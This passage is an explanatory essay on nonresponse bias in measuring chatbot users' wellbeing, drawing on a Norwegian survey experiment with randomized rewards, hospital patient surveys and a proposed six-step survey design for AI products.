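An estimate from any one sample of 79 will be somewhat off. The silent users' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.16, so it would usually fall between 5.9 and 6.5. Pursuing 158 people would cut the standard error to 0.11.

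The method depends on reaching nearly everyone in the subsample. A typical draw of 79 would include 28 users at 8, 32 at 6 and 19 at 3. If only the 40 highest scorers replied, they would average 7.4, and the estimate would be 0.21 × 7.0 + 0.79 × 7.4 = 7.3, which is further from the truth than the 7.0 the company had before it pursued anyone. This could realistically happen, since the Doncaster therapy service phoned former patients who had not returned its questionnaire and still heard from only about half.

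Pursuit narrows the possible range of the true mean even when some people still don't answer. If 40 of the 79 answered, the other 39 would represent 390 users whose scores could be anything from 0 to 10. Ignoring sampling error, the true mean would lie between about 4.4 and 8.3, compared with 1.5 to 9.4 before the pursuit.

Researchers often follow up with people by a different method from the one that failed, which can introduce a new error. If users answer half a point higher on the phone than on a screen, phoning the silent users would raise the estimate by 0.79 × 0.5, or about 0.4 points. A company could instead phone people only to ask them to fill in the same written form. It could also phone a random sample of users from the start to measure the difference, as CMS does.

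### A Norwegian test with records for everyone

Offering money is another way to reach reluctant people. Dutz and colleagues tested this in a survey about the first COVID-19 lockdown. In April 2020 Statistics Norway, the national statistics agency, drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited most of them to answer online. It randomly assigned these people a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of receiving a prepaid card worth about $110 if they finished the survey. The table compares participants' jobs and earnings with official records for the full population.

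| | No reward | 7% or 10% chance of the card | Everyone, from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 45.7% | 51.6% | |
| Average monthly earnings before the lockdown | $3,666 | about $4,030 | $3,096 |
| No longer employed after the lockdown | 7.9% | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| Reported furlough or unemployment | 3.4% | 6.8% | |

The reward increased participation but made the earnings estimate less accurate. Participants without a reward earned 18% more than the population, and those with the larger reward earned 30% more. The reward also turned an underestimate of job loss into an overestimate.

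Because the agency assigned rewards at random, the researchers could work out what the additional participants were like. If everyone who would answer for nothing would also answer for a reward, then:

additional participants' average = (0.516 × 4,030 − 0.457 × 3,666) / (0.516 − 0.457)

This gives about $6,800 a month, nearly twice the average for those who answered without a reward. The figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about $3,400 to $10,200. The evidence on employment is firmer. About 32% of the additional participants had gone on furlough or become unemployed, compared with 3% of the others.

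Reminders shifted the sample in the opposite direction. People who answered only after a reminder on April 27 had lower earnings and were less likely to have a job than those who answered earlier. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonparticipants, who tended to earn more, saw the invitation and decided it was not worth their time, while others, who tended to earn less, never saw it.

Several standard corrections failed because of this mixture. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling raised the error in the job-loss figure from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points in the high-reward group. A Heckman selection model that used the rewards estimated that 83% of adults had a job before the lockdown. The true figure was 57%, and a plain average among people who answered without a reward would have been 63%. The model treated all nonparticipants as more extreme versions of the people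 whom money had persuaded, but many were unaware of the survey.

The study also led J-PAL, a research network on poverty, to change its advice. J-PAL had told researchers that they would reduce bias by raising the response rate in a subsample and giving that subsample's answers more weight. That is true if nearly everyone in the subsample answers, but the Norwegian survey shows why a modest increase may not help.

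### Using rewards and reminders as a test

Few chatbot companies could look up how users who don't respond are doing, but randomly assigning rewards for responding can reveal nonresponse bias without any records. The groups start out alike, so if their answers differ, at least one group of respondents is unrepresentative. In Norway, the doubling of reported furlough and unemployment would have been enough to reveal a problem.

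The test assumes that a reward changes who answers but not what they say. Dutz and colleagues could check this for factual questions. They found that 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the records, with little difference between reward groups. A payment might affect a mood score more directly, because people may feel grateful to whoever pays them.

A survey can be biased even when different groups give similar answers. Average earnings after the lockdown were almost the same with and without a reward, but both figures were more than 20% too high. Rewards may also fail to attract more respondents. In *Incentives and participation in a medical survey*, another Norwegian trial, scratch cards and prize draws did not raise participation, but phone reminders brought in a further 15% of the sample.

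Reminders must be used more carefully when a survey asks about mood. In the lockdown survey, everyone received reminders on the same dates, so Dutz and colleagues had to assume that people's answers would not change between reminders. That assumption is reasonable for last month's earnings but not for how someone feels today. A company could instead send reminders to a random half of the people who have not answered, and ask everyone about the same week.

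### A survey for an AI product

A chatbot company could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Fix the group at sign-up.** Each month, draw a random sample of new users before their first conversation and record how they feel. Everyone in the sample stays in the results, including people who leave the next day.
2. **Keep the chatbot out of the timing.** Separate software chooses when to send each question, using random times where the aim is to measure everyday mood. The chatbot does not know who is in the sample and never sees the answers. The software logs every question it schedules, sends and displays, so the company can see where answers go missing.
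3. **Contact people who have left.** Hospital surveys reach discharged patients at home, but most apps ask only inside the product. Email, text messages or an outside survey company can reach some former users.
4. **Randomize rewards and reminders**, and compare the answers between groups.
5. **Pursue a random tenth of the people who remain silent**, and try to reach all of them.
6. **Publish the denominator**, with current and former users shown separately.

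Here is what such a report might look like eight weeks after 10,000 people signed up:

| | Still using the chatbot | Have left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original sample | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Answered the first invitation | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Silent | 4,200 | 3,600 | 7,800 |
| Pursued at random | 420 | 360 | 780 |
| Answered when pursued | 294 | 180 | 474 |
| Share of the sample still unrepresented | 21% | 45% | 31% |

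An ordinary dashboard would show the average of 1,800 answers and perhaps a response rate of 30%. This table shows that four in ten people have left and that the survey has no answers from nearly half of those who left. On a scale from 0 to 10, the worst-case bounds for the full sample would be 3.1 points apart, compared with 7.8 without following up with people who did not answer.

CMS already provides some of this openness. It publishes each hospital's response rate alongside its scores, marks scores based on fewer than 100 surveys, and requires survey companies to label any results they calculate themselves as unofficial. No comparable body oversees wellbeing scores for chatbots, so a company that followed all six steps would still be checking its own work unless it handed the sampling and analysis to someone else.

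### Asking only people who opt in

Anderson and colleagues propose following up with users days or weeks after a conversation, and suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing. They would repeat these evaluations after major updates. The follow-ups would be opt-in, which is part of their answer to the objection that tracking people's lives invites surveillance. They also point out that companies already train chatbots on engagement, that this can affect people's lives too, and that nobody audits it for that effect.

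Opting in adds another step at which unhappy users can drop out of the data. If the 210 respondents in the 1,000-user example were the only users who opted in, and all of them answered, the company could report a 100% response rate, but the average would still be 7.0 instead of 6.2.

The company still needs consent, but it can choose when to ask. If it asks at sign-up, the chatbot's later effect on people cannot influence who agrees. People who feel bad at the start may still be more likely to refuse, so the report should give the share who agreed. Anyone who agrees and later withdraws should count as missing.

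### Burden, privacy and people who are unwell

Surveys need not burden users much. HCAHPS takes about eight minutes, and a mood question takes a few seconds. A company with 100 million users could learn a great deal from a random sample of 10,000, so 99.99% of users would see no survey. This might interrupt users less than asking for a rating after every chat.

Following up with a second survey method gets more answers but costs more. Most hospitals use only one method, and Beckett, Elliott and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed Mode Substantially Increases Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems*, suggest that some may be reluctant to pay for a second. Even at $100 a person, pursuing the 780 people in the table would cost $78,000, which a large AI company could easily afford every month. A small therapy app could pursue 80 people and accept a wider margin of error.

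Privacy is a harder problem because the company has to keep contact details for people who have left, some of whom left because they no longer trusted it. An outside survey company could hold the details, delete them after the last follow-up and pass on only anonymous answers. Users might also answer more honestly if they knew the chatbot would never have access to their answers. People who ask for all their data to be deleted should have it deleted, and the company can still count them as missing without knowing who they are.

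Persistent follow-up can also turn into harassment. Researchers can reasonably try a second or third channel when someone may not have seen the email, but they should stop contacting anyone who clearly refuses. The report should list refusals separately from other nonresponse, because an increase in refusals after an update could be a warning sign.

Some users who do not answer will be seriously unwell, and repeated messages could add to their distress. The PHQ-9 also asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a company that sends it to thousands of former users will receive answers that need a prompt response. The company should either have trained staff ready to reply before it sends the first questionnaire or use the eight-question version, which omits that item. HCAHPS offers little guidance because it excludes psychiatric patients. According to CMS's *What's New* (2026), it has allowed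 someone else to answer for a patient since 2025, but a relative can report on a hospital stay more reliably than on a person's mood.

A company might decide not to contact users whose last messages suggested a crisis, except to offer help. That could be right for those users, but the company should still count them in the denominator, and its bounds should allow for all of them doing very badly.
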